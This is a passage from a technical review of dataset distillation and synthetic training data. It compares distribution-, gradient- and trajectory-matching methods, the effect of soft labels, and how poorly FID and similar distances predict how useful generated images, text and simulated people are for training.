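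A method called M3D instead applies a kernel such as the Gaussian to compare more than the means. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Distillation via the Wasserstein Metric*, change both the distance and the network. They first train a classifier on the full labelled set and use its features. For each class, they look for a few weighted points in feature space with the smallest squared Wasserstein-2 distance to the real images' features. The algorithm alternates between finding the cheapest transport plan, which is also used to adjust the weights, and moving each point to the average of the real features assigned to it. Because the weights are free, the best plan sends each real image to its nearest point, which makes this the k-means clustering problem. Gradient descent then produces one image for each point, with an extra term that keeps the mean and variance of each layer's activations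 close to those of the real class.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Distillation with Neural Characteristic Function*, compare the characteristic functions of real and synthetic features at 1,024 frequencies. They train a small second network to pick frequencies where the difference is large, while adjusting the synthetic images to reduce it. With fixed frequency weights and squared differences, this would be a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Their loss averages the unsquared differences, so it is never larger than the corresponding MMD. Chen and Selvan interpret choosing the frequencies as learning the kernel. The features come from blends of untrained and trained networks. According to *TGDD* (2025), most distribution-matching methods use random networks instead.

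A distance between distributions depends on the task when it is computed on features from a trained classifier. The distance does not include a loss, but the labels used to train the classifier determined which differences between images the features preserve.

### Matching the training process

The most direct approach minimises R_Q(A(P)), the real-data loss of the model trained on the synthetic set. The loss of the model trained on the target data does not depend on P, so this also minimises the transfer gap, apart from the error of estimating it on a sample. The method needs an inner optimisation that trains the model and an outer one that adjusts the synthetic images. An early algorithm takes a training step on the synthetic images, measures the updated model's loss on real images, and differentiates back through the step to find how each pixel should change. Training normally takes many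 steps, and differentiating through all of them takes a lot of computation. According to Qin, Deng and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *A Label is Worth a Thousand Images in Dataset Distillation*, a strong recent version called Ra-BPTT can handle only one or two images per class on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes, even at reduced resolution.

Gradient matching is a cheaper substitute. It compares the gradient of the training loss on real images with the gradient on synthetic ones. If the two agree at some setting of the weights, one training step on either set produces the same model. In its basic form, with random networks, this is also a squared MMD, with the kernel

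k(z, z′) = E_θ[∇ℓ_θ(z)·∇ℓ_θ(z′)]

where z is an image with its label and ∇ℓ_θ(z) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights θ. The kernel therefore depends on the labels, the loss and the architecture. In practice, the algorithm also trains the network on the synthetic set between updates, and Chen and Selvan note that the identity no longer covers this version.

Trajectory matching compares weights over a longer stretch of training. It saves the weights at many points during training on real data, starts from one of these checkpoints, trains for several steps on the synthetic images, and compares the result with the weights that real training reached. This is a variant of the parameter discrepancy in which both runs start from the same point. A new model trained only on synthetic images cannot restart from real checkpoints, so small errors from successive segments can accumulate,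 as *Dataset Distillation* (2023) describes.

### Accuracy at equal budgets

The table gives percentage test accuracy on CIFAR-10 at three budgets. The Ra-BPTT row comes from Qin and colleagues. The other rows come from Wang and colleagues, whose network scored slightly higher on the full data.

| Method | 1 image per class | 10 images | 50 images | Full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random real images | 14.4 | 26.0 | 43.4 | 84.8 |
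| Mean features, random networks | 26.0 | 48.9 | 63.0 | 84.8 |
| M3D (richer kernel) | 45.3 | 63.5 | 69.9 | 84.8 |
| Neural characteristic function | 49.5 | 71.8 | 77.4 | 84.8 |
| Gradient matching | 28.3 | 44.9 | 53.9 | 84.8 |
| Gradient matching with augmentation | 28.8 | 52.1 | 60.6 | 84.8 |
| Trajectory matching | 46.3 | 65.3 | 71.6 | 84.8 |
| Ra-BPTT (two-level) | 53.2 | 69.4 | 75.3 | 81.5 |

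Trajectory matching beats mean-feature matching by 20 points with one image per class and by 9 points with 50. Using the task seems to help most when the synthetic set is too small to resemble the real distribution in any detail. But the characteristic-function method, whose distance contains no loss, scores higher than trajectory matching, and it also scores higher than Ra-BPTT from 10 images per class upwards.

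The methods in these comparisons differ in much more than the discrepancy. The characteristic-function method uses trained features and packs several smaller images into each stored one, and its full version can also use altered labels and fine-tuning. Augmentation alone, which randomly distorts the images during matching and training, adds 7 points to gradient matching at a budget of 10. Wu and colleagues say M3D performs almost the same as methods with a linear kernel. That is clearly wrong for the original mean-feature method in the table, but closer to the truth for an improved version, IDM. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 10, IDM scores 58.6% against 63.5% for M3D, but it beats M3D by 45.1% to 42.4% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

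Wang and colleagues ran a cleaner test by removing only the network that picks the frequencies. Neither version used fine-tuning or altered labels. Without the network, accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 10 images per class fell from 68.9% to 65.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has larger images, it fell from 24.3% to 14.2%. Making the discrepancy harder to reduce therefore improved the training set. Checking more frequencies also helped. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 62% with 16 frequencies to about 67% with 1,024, and then levelled off.

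Liu and colleagues did not use CIFAR-10, but results for several families exist on Tiny ImageNet.

| Method | 1 image per class | 10 images | 50 images | Full data, same type of network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random real images | 1.4 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 37.6 |
| Mean features, random networks | 3.9 | 12.9 | 24.1 | 37.6 |
| Trajectory matching | 8.8 | 23.2 | 28.0 | 37.6 |
| Ra-BPTT (two-level) | 20.1 | 24.4 | – | 38.5 |
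| Neural characteristic function | 18.2 | 26.8 | 29.6 | 37.6 |
| Wasserstein | 7.6 | 41.8 | 59.4 | 63.5 |

The Wasserstein method trains a much stronger network, so its raw accuracy is not comparable with the other rows. At 50 images per class, it reaches 94% of the full-data accuracy, compared with 79% for the characteristic-function method. At one image per class, it reaches only 12%, compared with 48% for the characteristic-function method.

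When the small set has one image per class, the Wasserstein distance cannot explain any of the Wasserstein method's advantage over mean matching. The single point with the smallest squared Wasserstein-2 distance to a class is the class mean, so both methods have the same target if they use the same feature space. Yet Liu and colleagues report that, with other refinements removed from both methods, MMD matching did no better than chance at this size and the Wasserstein method did better. They suggest that MMD fails because it compares only means, but the networks that supply the features seem a more likely cause.

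Their other experiments support this. They kept the Wasserstein distance but took features from different layers of the network, and accuracy on Tiny ImageNet at 10 images per class rose from 2.4% with layer 5 to 11.3% with layer 10 and 41.8% with layer 18. They also compared the Wasserstein term with an ordinary classification loss in its place. When the extra term matched activation statistics separately for each class, the Wasserstein version was better by about one or two points on each of three datasets. When the extra term pooled the statistics over all classes, the Wasserstein version was 9 points worse on ImageNet-1K.

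The ranking of methods also depends on how balanced the real data is. Wu and colleagues cite results on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the largest class has 5,000 images and the smallest has 25. Trajectory matching, which was well ahead on the balanced data, scored 23.9%, while mean-feature matching scored 49.9%, no better than randomly chosen real images.

### Final discrepancy and accuracy

These results tables list each method's accuracy but not the discrepancy its finished set reached, so they do not show whether a synthetic set with a smaller discrepancy trains a better model. Comparing the methods' own training objectives would not show this either, because an MMD in one feature space and a Wasserstein distance in another are not on the same scale. A proper test would compute the same discrepancy, in the same feature space, for finished sets from many methods and compare the resulting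 ranking with accuracy.

Chen and Selvan's warning that a smaller discrepancy need not mean better accuracy rests on theory, not on an experiment. *A Comprehensive Survey of Dataset Distillation* (2023) provides some indirect evidence by describing plots from Zhao and Bilen, who introduced mean-feature matching. In these plots, sets made by matching gradients or parameters left much of the real data's feature space uncovered, although they trained good models. But a two-dimensional plot is only a rough guide to distance in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

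*Beyond Dataset Distillation* (2026) argues the opposite, that condensation is equivalent to matching distributions. Its proof concerns a model that memorises the synthetic examples and recognises each real one with some probability. Under a further assumption, maximising the sum of these probabilities is the same as minimising the discrepancy between the distributions. However, a closer match may not improve accuracy, even for a model that memorises. In the earlier two-point example, copying the label of the nearest training point is the same as using the midpoint rule, and moving both points inwards halved the Wasserstein-1 distance without changing the accuracy.

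### Soft labels

Many recent methods change the labels as well as the images. A hard label names one class, such as "dog", while a soft label gives a probability for every class. These probabilities usually come from a teacher, which is a network already trained on the full real dataset. The idea of changing both labels and images goes back at least to *Soft-Label Dataset Distillation and Text Dataset Distillation* (2019), which adjusts them together by gradient descent.

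Qin and colleagues tested how much the labels contribute by replacing the synthetic images with randomly chosen real training images, which they gave soft labels from a teacher model. On ImageNet-1K they compared this with SRe²L, a method that creates images whose activation statistics in a trained network match those of the real data, then gives them soft labels. The figures are test accuracy in per cent for the same type of network.

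| Training images and labels | 1 image per class | 10 images | 50 images | 200 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random real images, hard labels | 0.6 | 3.9 | 20.4 | 37.8 |
| Random real images, one soft label each | 6.6 | 23.9 | 47.9 | 56.8 |
| SRe²L images, 300 soft labels each | 2.9 | 21.3 | 46.8 | 57.0 |
| Random real images, labelled as in SRe²L | 1.6 | 25.8 | 54.3 | 57.7 |

At 50 images per class, soft labels raised the accuracy of random images by 27 points. With the same labelling procedure, the synthetic images scored 7.5 points lower than random ones, so the labels account for all of this method's gain on this dataset at that budget.

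The result is weaker on small datasets. On CIFAR-10 at 10 images per class, training on random images with a teacher's soft labels gives 46.3% accuracy, close to the 48.9% from mean-feature matching with hard labels but far below the 69.4% from Ra-BPTT. Ra-BPTT learns soft labels as well as images, so its advantage does not come from the images alone.

Soft labels help because they carry information about which classes resemble each other. A fully trained teacher puts nearly all the probability on one class, so its labels carry less of this information. The best teacher for a small training set is often one that has not finished training. For one photograph of a German shepherd, the teacher that worked best at one image per class gave its highest probability, only 2%, to "bison".

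This seriously confounds a test of distances. The transfer gap compares two training sets under the same learner, but a teacher's labels add information from the full dataset that the synthetic images may not contain. The Wasserstein method reaches 94% of full-data accuracy on Tiny ImageNet with 50 images per class, but this therefore does not show that those images came close enough to the real distribution. On ImageNet-1K, the method does score higher than Qin and colleagues' randomly chosen images, by 38.2% to 25.8% with 10 images per class and by 57.6% to 54.3% with 50, so its images probably add something, although the training recipes may differ.

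The benchmark *DD-Ranking* (2025) separates these effects with two measurements. Hard label recovery is the accuracy of a model trained on all the real data minus the accuracy of one trained on the synthetic images, both with hard labels. With the 0–1 loss, this is the transfer gap, except that the benchmark tunes the learning rate separately. Improvement over random compares the synthetic set with the same number of random real images, using the method's own labels and training recipe for both.

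On CIFAR-10 at 50 images per class, the transfer gap was 16.5 points for trajectory matching, 25.1 for mean-feature matching, 26.3 for gradient matching and 62.9 for SRe²L. The first three beat random images by 12 to 21 points, while SRe²L did 6.5 points worse than random images. On ImageNet-1K, the benchmark tested seven methods that rely on soft labels, at three budgets each. Random images did better in 20 of the 21 comparisons, and the transfer gap with hard labels was always at least 39 points. Even models trained on pure noise images with soft labels did much better than guessing.

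### Changing the architecture

A condensed set is more useful if it also works for networks other than the one used to make it. Changing the network changes the learner and the loss class, so a discrepancy suited to the old network may miss differences that affect the new one. Wang and colleagues used a small three-layer convolutional network to make synthetic CIFAR-10 sets, then trained other architectures on them. These are the accuracies at 50 images per class.

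| Method | Original network | AlexNet | VGG-11 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching with augmentation | 59.9 | 53.3 | 51.0 | 47.3 |
| Mean features, random networks | 65.2 | 61.3 | 59.9 | 57.0 |
| Neural characteristic function | 77.4 | 75.5 | 75.5 | 73.8 |

Accuracy fell by 13 points for gradient matching, 8 for mean-feature matching and 4 for the characteristic-function method when ResNet-18 replaced the small network. At 10 images per class, switching to VGG-11 lowered accuracy from 64.3% to 50.3% for trajectory matching and from 71.8% to 68.0% for the characteristic-function method. The methods that match gradients or weights lost more accuracy than those that match features, which would be expected if matching gradients or weights fits the synthetic images to one network's training. This evidence is only suggestive, because there are few methods and they differ in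 many other ways. With ResNet-18, the transfer gap also widens by more than the drop in accuracy, because ResNet-18 does better than the small network when both train on all of CIFAR-10.

On ImageNet-1K, Liu and colleagues used ResNet-18 to make a synthetic training set with 50 images per class. A ResNet-18 trained on this set reached 57.8% accuracy and the larger ResNet-101 reached 62.6%, but a small vision transformer, which has a quite different structure, reached only 34.9%. They think the transformer needs more data. The synthetic images and their distance from the real ones are the same in all three cases, so no measure computed from the data alone could have predicted the difference.

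## Experiments that train on generated data and test on real data

A condensation algorithm adjusts each synthetic image to reduce a chosen discrepancy. A generative model instead learns to produce any number of new examples that resemble its training data, and researchers usually measure the distance between the generated and real data only after training. They can therefore compare several generators and check whether the one with the smallest distance also produces the best data for training other models.

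Researchers fit a generator to real labelled data and compute a distance between its output and real data, most often the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). They then train a task model, such as an image classifier, on the output alone and test it on fresh real examples. The generated data are the source P and the real data are the target Q. The transfer gap for the 0–1 loss is the accuracy of a model trained on real data minus the accuracy of this model. Since we can learn very little from one generator's distance and gap, it is more informative to check whether ranking many generators by distance gives the same order as ranking them by gap.

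Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, write that researchers had independently discovered this design at least four times, including once for medical data under the name "Train on Synthetic, Test on Real". Their contribution was to apply it to large generators of several kinds.

### ImageNet in 2019

Ravuri and Vinyals replaced every ImageNet training image with a generated image of the same class, trained a ResNet-50 classifier on the generated images, and tested it on real ones. They did this with images from three models. BigGAN-deep is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. VQ-VAE-2 learns to compress images into codes and then to generate new codes. The hierarchical autoregressive model (HAM) builds images piece by piece.

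| Training images | Resolution | FID | Accuracy on real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 128 × 128 | 1.61 | 68.8% |
| BigGAN-deep | 128 × 128 | 4.22 | 40.6% |
| HAM | 128 × 128 | 46.05 | 54.1% |
| Real | 256 × 256 | 2.47 | 73.1% |
| BigGAN-deep | 256 × 256 | 11.78 | 42.7% |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 256 × 256 | 38.05 | 54.8% |
| Real, encoded and decoded by VQ-VAE-2 | 256 × 256 | 8.69 | 69.9% |

VQ-VAE-2 has three times the FID of BigGAN-deep, yet a classifier trained on VQ-VAE-2's images is 12 points more accurate than one trained on BigGAN-deep's. At the lower resolution, HAM has eleven times the FID of BigGAN-deep, and a classifier trained on HAM's images is 13 points more accurate.

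VQ-VAE-2 compressed the real training images and restored them, and the results look nearly identical to the originals. BigGAN-deep has a truncation setting that trades variety for image quality, and at one value its images reach an FID of 7.42, slightly better than that of the restored images. But a classifier trained on those BigGAN-deep images scores 39.1%, 31 points lower than one trained on the restored images.

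Accuracy on individual classes shows where BigGAN-deep fails. The classifier trained on its images recognised no real balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners or spatulas, while the one trained on VQ-VAE-2 images recognised at least some real images of every class. A single FID for all 1,000 classes cannot show this, and Ravuri and Vinyals doubt that FIDs for single classes would be reliable, because estimates from few images are strongly biased.

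They also warn against treating high accuracy as proof of a good generator. A generator that had memorised the training set would score as well as the real data. One that mixed realistic images with noise unlike any real image might also score as well, because the noise need not affect how the classifier treats real inputs.

### What FID leaves out

FID did not predict how useful generated data was for training ImageNet classifiers, although it should be more likely to work for this task than for any other, because its features come from a network trained on ImageNet. Several of FID's properties can explain this result.

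The InceptionV3 features used to compute FID can respond strongly to changes that matter little for training. Restoring the compressed images raised FID from 2.47 to 8.69 but lowered the new classifier's accuracy by only three points. This is plausibly because compression leaves faint traces that affect these features but barely interfere with learning the classes.

FID also pools all classes, which can hide a lack of variety within each one. For example, a feature might have class averages with a variance of 9 and values that vary around those averages with a variance of 1, for a total of 10. If a generator gets the averages right but halves the standard deviation within every class, the total variance is 9.25. The feature then contributes (√10 − √9.25)² = 0.015 to the pooled Fréchet distance. Comparing each class separately would give (1 − ½)² = 0.25, 17 times as much. Even if the generator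 repeated a single image for each class, the feature would contribute only 0.026 to the pooled distance.

Fitting Gaussians to the features discards further information. Suppose a feature equals 3 in a tenth of real images and −⅓ in the rest, while a generator produces −3 in a tenth of its images and ⅓ in the rest. Both distributions have mean 0 and variance 1, so the Fréchet distance between them is 0, but the generator never produces a value found in real images. *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) correctly points out that the formula is also exact for some non-Gaussian families, so showing that features are not Gaussian does not by itself discredit FID. But real and generated features would have to belong to the same such family, and nothing guarantees that they do.

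FID ignores labels, so, like any comparison of inputs alone, it cannot detect that a generator draws cats when given the label "dog" and dogs when given the label "cat".

All these differences end up in one number, or drop out of it. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, split that number into parts. The cheapest way to turn one fitted Gaussian into the other moves each point x to a point T(x). For a direction w of length 1 in feature space, they define

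FD(w) = E[(w·(x − T(x)))²]

The values for any complete set of perpendicular directions add up to the Fréchet distance, so each direction has a definite share of it.

They applied this to the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 and COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. A single direction in the 2,048-dimensional feature space accounted for 24% of the FID. This direction runs from cluttered scenes to pictures of one subject, and the generated images lie too far towards the single-subject end. Raising the number of sampling steps from 15 to 50 improved the images' scores from ImageReward, a model of human preferences, but also raised FID, with two thirds of the rise along this direction.

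ImageReward does not measure how useful images are for training, so the result is indirect evidence here. Still, training on simpler scenes might do little harm to a classifier of single objects but considerable harm to a system that has to find objects in a crowded street, even though the shift would have the same effect on FID in both cases.

Their protein example shows even more clearly that a difference important to a task can contribute little to the Fréchet distance. In a set of generated protein structures, 58% had no beta sheets, a common type of fold. The direction that separates sheets from helices would matter most for training a model to recognise beta sheets, but it accounted for only 5.5% of the distance. A direction associated with overly regular structures accounted for 66%.

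These shares can depend heavily on the feature network. Lee and Kim blurred real video clips by an amount that changed from frame to frame, which made the clips flicker. With features from I3D, a network trained to recognise actions, the leading direction for blur accounted for 33% of the distance and the leading direction for flicker 2%. With features from another video network, VideoMAE-v2, the shares were 6% and 47%. A low distance computed with I3D would therefore be weak evidence that the clips suit a task that depends on motion.

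### Later image generators

Newer generators score much better on FID than those of 2019. *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification* (2023) reports FIDs of 1.21 and 1.76 in two settings, obtained by fine-tuning the text-to-image model Imagen on ImageNet. In this case, generated data with a very low FID also improved classification.

Better-looking generated images do not guarantee that a classifier trained on them will be more accurate on real photographs. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) compared thirteen openly available text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025. With each model, they generated 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes, trained a ResNet-50 on only those images, and tested it on real photographs. They chose the final version of each classifier by its loss on generated images, as someone without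 real data would have to. When the prompt was just the class name, newer generators tended to produce worse training data. Generators that followed prompts more faithfully also tended to train less accurate classifiers.

The study reports no correlation with FID, but it examines why the images fail. One test converted every image into a depth map, which keeps shapes and removes colour and texture. Another used a classifier limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which forces it to rely on texture. The gap between training on real and on generated images was much smaller for depth maps. Newer generators evidently get shapes roughly right but textures wrong.

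The other problem is a lack of variety. Adamkiewicz and colleagues measure density, which counts how many generated images fall close to real ones, and coverage, the share of real images that have a generated image nearby. A generator that produces many versions of one attractive, typical dog can have high density and low coverage. They conclude that newer models mostly produce a narrow range of pleasing images. Prompting with detailed descriptions of real photographs improved accuracy, but this is a best case, because people who need synthetic data usually don't have those photographs.

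The contrast with the fine-tuned Imagen probably comes from what the generator learned about ImageNet rather than from image quality. Fine-tuning trains a generator on ImageNet's own photographs, including the dull and badly framed ones, while a class name doesn't tell a general-purpose model what those photographs are like.

### Adding generated data to real data

Many people want generated data to supplement a real dataset, and the generator that best replaces real data may not be the best one for this. Ravuri and Vinyals added images from each generator to the full ImageNet training set. The most useful images came from BigGAN-deep at low truncation, which produces clean images with little variety. These had been the worst replacements for real data, yet some sets of them raised top-5 accuracy by about 0.2%. Top-5 accuracy counts a prediction as correct if the right class is among the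 model's first five guesses. Images from VQ-VAE-2 were less useful as a supplement, although they had been better replacements.

No integral probability metric (IPM) to the target can reflect this reversal. If a share s of the training distribution comes from a generator P and the rest from the target Q, the IPM between the mixture and Q is s times the IPM between P and Q. If every generator supplies the same share, the metric therefore ranks them in the same order whether their images replace real data or are added to it. How useful generated images are as a supplement depends on what the real sample lacks, which the distance between P and Q does not measure.

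Wu and colleagues supplemented real retinal images with synthetic ones, and measured both how close the synthetic images were to the real ones and how useful they were for training. Their main dataset contains photographs of the back of the eye. In the training set, 78,537 photographs show no glaucoma that needs referral and only 2,616 do. They generated another 75,921 glaucoma images to balance the classes, so about 97% of the positive training images were synthetic. They then trained two networks to detect glaucoma and averaged the networks' F1 scores, which combine the share of cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct. For a second task, outlining three layers of the retina in cross-sectional scans, they trained on 200 synthetic scans and tested on 50 real ones.

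Wu and colleagues obtained generators of different quality by taking ten checkpoints from the training of StyleGAN3 and varying the number of sampling steps in two diffusion models. They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. The ideal value here is −1, because a low distance and a high score are both desirable.

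| Generator and task | Variants | Range of FID | τ, FID and task score | τ for all seven measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN3, glaucoma | 10 | 17 to 176 | 0.69 | 0.64 to 0.69 |
| Medfusion (diffusion), glaucoma | 7 | 68 to 149 | −0.24 | −0.43 to −0.24 |
| DDPM (diffusion), retinal layers | 7 | 126 to 213 | −0.14 | −0.33 to −0.05 |

For StyleGAN3, a τ of 0.69 means that FID ranked 38 of the 45 pairs in the wrong order. As the generator trained longer, FID fell from 176 to 17, but the generated data mostly became a worse supplement. The result is statistically significant, though all ten variants are checkpoints of one model on one dataset.

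The diffusion results are much weaker evidence against FID. The correlations have the right sign, and with seven variants a measure must order at least 18 of the 21 pairs correctly to reach the usual 5% significance level. A moderately useful measure would often fall short of that. The study is best read as inconclusive about whether FID helps for these two models.

The seven measures included two versions of MMD and a Fréchet distance that used features from RETFound, a network trained on retinal images. All seven gave much the same ranking of the variants, and none was reliable. Using a feature extractor trained on images from the same domain did not solve the problem in this study, although other studies find that the choice of features matters a great deal.

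Wu and colleagues suggest that the cause may be low variety, too few difficult cases and labels that do not quite fit the images, but they do not claim to know the mechanism. To check the labels, they applied classifiers trained on real data to the generated photographs, and the classifiers recognised glaucoma in 93% to 94% of the photographs. In the cross-sectional scans, the layers drawn by a model trained on real data scored only 78% for overlap with the generator's labels, where 100% is perfect agreement.

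In the glaucoma task, every synthetic image is positive, so a network can reduce its training loss by learning to detect traces of the generator, which does not help it identify glaucoma in real patients. The study does not test whether this happens. The effect may also vary between checkpoints for reasons unrelated to how well their images depict glaucoma.

### A score linked to the classifier

*Discriminative Span as a Predictor of Synthetic Data Utility via Classifier Reconstruction* (Desai and Narendra, 2026) proposes a measure that takes the task into account. It applies when positive examples are scarce and a generator turns real negative images into synthetic positives, for example by adding signs of pneumonia to healthy chest scans.

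A pretrained network first represents each image as a vector. Subtracting the vector of the real image from that of its synthetic version shows what the generator changed. A linear classifier trained on real positives and negatives has a weight vector w, the direction that separates the classes. Discriminative Span measures how much of w can be built from the generator's changes:

DS = 1 − |w − w′| / |w|

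Here w′ is the combination of the main directions of change that comes closest to w. A penalty on large coefficients keeps noise from inflating the score. If the generator changes only the background of a scan and w depends only on the lungs, w′ and DS are both zero. If the changes can reproduce w completely, DS is 1.

The evaluation used five tasks: pneumonia in chest X-rays, skin lesions, telling horses from zebras, telling apples from oranges, and an artificial task with watermarks. For each task, Desai and Narendra trained three networks on real negatives and synthetic positives, and took the best F1 score on the test set. They then correlated this score with each measure across the five tasks, using three pretrained networks to compute the vectors.

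| Measure | CLIP | DINOv2 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance (ideal: −1) | 0.52 | 0.11 | −0.96 |
| Embedding similarity | −0.29 | −0.05 | 0.40 |
| Discriminative Span | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Linear probe accuracy | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The Fréchet distance predicts usefulness almost perfectly with ResNet-18 features, hardly at all with DINOv2, and in the wrong direction with CLIP. Embedding similarity, which measures how close synthetic and real images are, predicts it poorly with every set of features. Discriminative Span does much better, but linear probing beats it with every set. Linear probing trains a simple classifier on the features, and the classifier's accuracy shows how easily a straight boundary separates the classes.

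Desai and Narendra defend their measure, DS, because a linear probe needs additional real positives for testing, which are missing in this setting. They also argue that DS can show which directions the generator fails to cover. Both points are reasonable, but the probe's success raises a more serious doubt about the whole comparison. By their description, the probe is both trained and tested on real positives, so its accuracy depends on how easy the task is and hardly, if at all, on the synthetic images. If it still predicts the final score almost perfectly, the five tasks may differ mainly in difficulty, and DS may also be picking up difficulty. Comparing several generators on one task would settle this. With only five data points, even a correlation of 0.8 could be due to chance.

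### Generated text

Language models can write labelled training examples from a description of the task. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares, 2026) compared training on such data with training on the same amount of human-written data for four tasks, always testing on real examples. Each figure in the first column is the best result among datasets written by up to four language models.

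| Task and score (%) | Generated data | Human data | A random third of the human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment on a five-point scale, accuracy | 43.0 | 58.1 | 54.2 |
| Emotions in tweets, overlap with true labels | 40.8 | 59.0 | 58.9 |
| Parts of speech, accuracy | 82.2 | 93.0 | 92.1 |
| Sentence structure, correct links between words | 24.9 | 93.2 | 92.1 |

Training on a third of the human data gave better results on every task than training on the full generated set, so adding more generated text of the same kind seems unlikely to close the gap.

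Lago and colleagues compare datasets by how a model's predictions behave during training, rather than by their texts. While a model trains on a dataset, they record the probability it gives to the correct label of each example. The average of this probability over training is the example's confidence, the standard deviation is its variability, and the share of the time the model gets the example right is its correctness. Each example becomes a point with these three coordinates, and the Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two datasets' sets of points are. On the sentiment task, data written by Llama was close to the human data by this distance, but a model trained on it was right only 40.7% of the time, 17 percentage points below the model trained on human data.

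This mismatch may occur because the measure reflects how easily a model learns a dataset's own labels, without comparing them with labels from another source. It can therefore miss a concept shift, for instance if the language model and human annotators separate "positive" from "very positive" at different points.

For sentence structure, the distance and the accuracy agree, since the clouds differ greatly from the human one and the trained models fail. Wrong labels are again the most likely cause. Lago and colleagues had to repair about 28% of the generated structures to make them valid trees, and a valid tree can still be incorrect. The study does not report how strongly distance and accuracy correlate, so it gives examples of agreement and disagreement but no estimate of how often each occurs.

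### Simulated people for training robots

Robots that will work with people often train with simulated people first. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) tested whether the most lifelike simulation gives the best training. They built eight models of motorway drivers and six models of a person handing over an object. All except two random driver models used recordings of real people. They trained a robot policy, the rule that selects the robot's actions, against each model, and tested every policy against a second set of models fitted to other recordings. No policy was tested with real drivers, so the results are only a proxy for performance among them.

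They measured success by regret, which is 0 if the model selected by the distance trains the best policy and 1 if it trains the worst. To compute the Fréchet distance between simulated and human movements, they first reduced the movements to a few features, using either principal components or an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input.

| Task and features | Feature settings tried | Regret when choosing by Fréchet distance |
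|---|---|---|
| Driving, autoencoder | 9 | 0 to 0.01 in six settings, 0.45 to 0.85 in three |
| Driving, principal components | 7 | 0.85 in all |
| Handover, autoencoder | 9 | 1 in all |
| Handover, principal components | 5 | 1 in all |

In the handover task, the model with the smallest Fréchet distance was always the worst training partner. Judging from the other scores, this model imitates recorded hand movements closely but does not react to the robot. The missing reactions, which a comparison of the person's movements alone cannot detect, may partly explain the result. They cannot be the whole explanation, because another model that ignores the robot and moves the hand along an ellipse trained a policy close to the best.

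On the driving task, changing only the size of the autoencoder moved the regret from 0 to 0.85, and nothing about the features indicated in advance which size was right. Jiang and colleagues also tried measures of density, coverage and variety, but none worked across both tasks and all features.

Their tests also produced negative transfer gaps. Against drivers that follow a standard rule called the Intelligent Driver Model, the policy trained with that type of driver earned an average reward of 26.9, and policies trained with five other types earned more. Three of those five types were learned models that crashed in 45% to 63% of simulations, far more often than human drivers do. Jiang and colleagues suggest that training with difficult drivers makes a policy more robust, up to a point. Two models that drove at random crashed even more often, and training with them produced poor policies.

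These negative gaps suggest, by the reasoning behind the transfer bound, that the learner was some way from the optimum when it trained on the target type, although the drivers it trained and tested on came from different recordings. Reinforcement learning also differs from the theorem's setting because the robot's actions affect which situations it encounters, so the training data do not come from a fixed distribution.

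### When the distance ranked generators correctly

The clearest success is in Ravuri and Vinyals' own data. BigGAN-deep starts each image from random numbers, and truncation redraws any number that is further from zero than a set limit. Reducing that limit makes the images cleaner but less varied.

| Truncation | FID | Accuracy on real images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20.75 | 5.1% |
| 0.42 | 15.93 | 13.3% |
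| 0.50 | 14.37 | 15.7% |
| 0.60 | 12.41 | 25.5% |
| 0.80 | 9.24 | 32.9% |
| 1.00 | 7.42 | 39.1% |
| 1.50 | 11.78 | 42.7% |
| 2.00 | 28.67 | 41.0% |

From 0.20 to 1.00, FID falls and accuracy rises at every step. Above 1.00, FID rises again while accuracy stays roughly level. FID orders 20 of the 28 pairs of settings correctly, and the setting with the lowest FID has an accuracy only 3.6 points below the best. FID is therefore more useful than it appears from the correlation that Ravuri and Vinyals stress, which has a magnitude of only 0.16 over all eight settings. The Inception Score, an older measure that is higher for confidently recognisable images, is highest at 0.20, where accuracy is 5%.

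They also cite an earlier study of smaller GANs, in which classifiers were more accurate when trained on images from GANs with better FIDs. In both cases the generators were of the same kind and their images replaced the real data. In the truncation experiment, the settings also differed mainly in how varied the images were, which affects both the covariances in FID and what a classifier can learn. Comparing BigGAN-deep with VQ-VAE-2 changes the kind of generator, and therefore the small artefacts that the features respond to. The StyleGAN3 checkpoints came from one generator, but their images supplemented real ones, and the ranking was reversed.

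The other successes depended on which features were used to compute the distance. In the study by Desai and Narendra, the Fréchet distance worked with ResNet-18 vectors. ResNet-18 was also one of the three networks they trained for the task, so its features may have been closer to what the classifiers used, but with five tasks this is only a guess. In the driving task, the distance worked with six of nine autoencoders. In both studies, the researchers could identify the right features only after training the task models, the step the distance was supposed to make unnecessary. In 2019, training an ImageNet classifier on rented computers took 45 minutes and cost about $85, or took ten hours and cost $15.

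## Comparisons across many models and many shifts

The experiments so far changed the training data and recorded the effect on the model. In other studies, researchers leave both distributions unchanged, compute a distance between source and target for many models and test sets, and check whether larger distances go with larger errors. Such studies can show that distance predicts error, but not that reducing the distance would reduce the error.

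Most of these studies report Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which is 1 when the cases fall in the same order by distance as by error, around 0 when the two orders are unrelated, and −1 when they are opposite. The result depends heavily on which cases a study compares. The distance between two hospitals' raw scans is the same for every model, so it cannot be used to rank models, although it may rank hospitals well. To rank models, researchers have to compute the distance in each model's features.

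### Ranking models on the same shift

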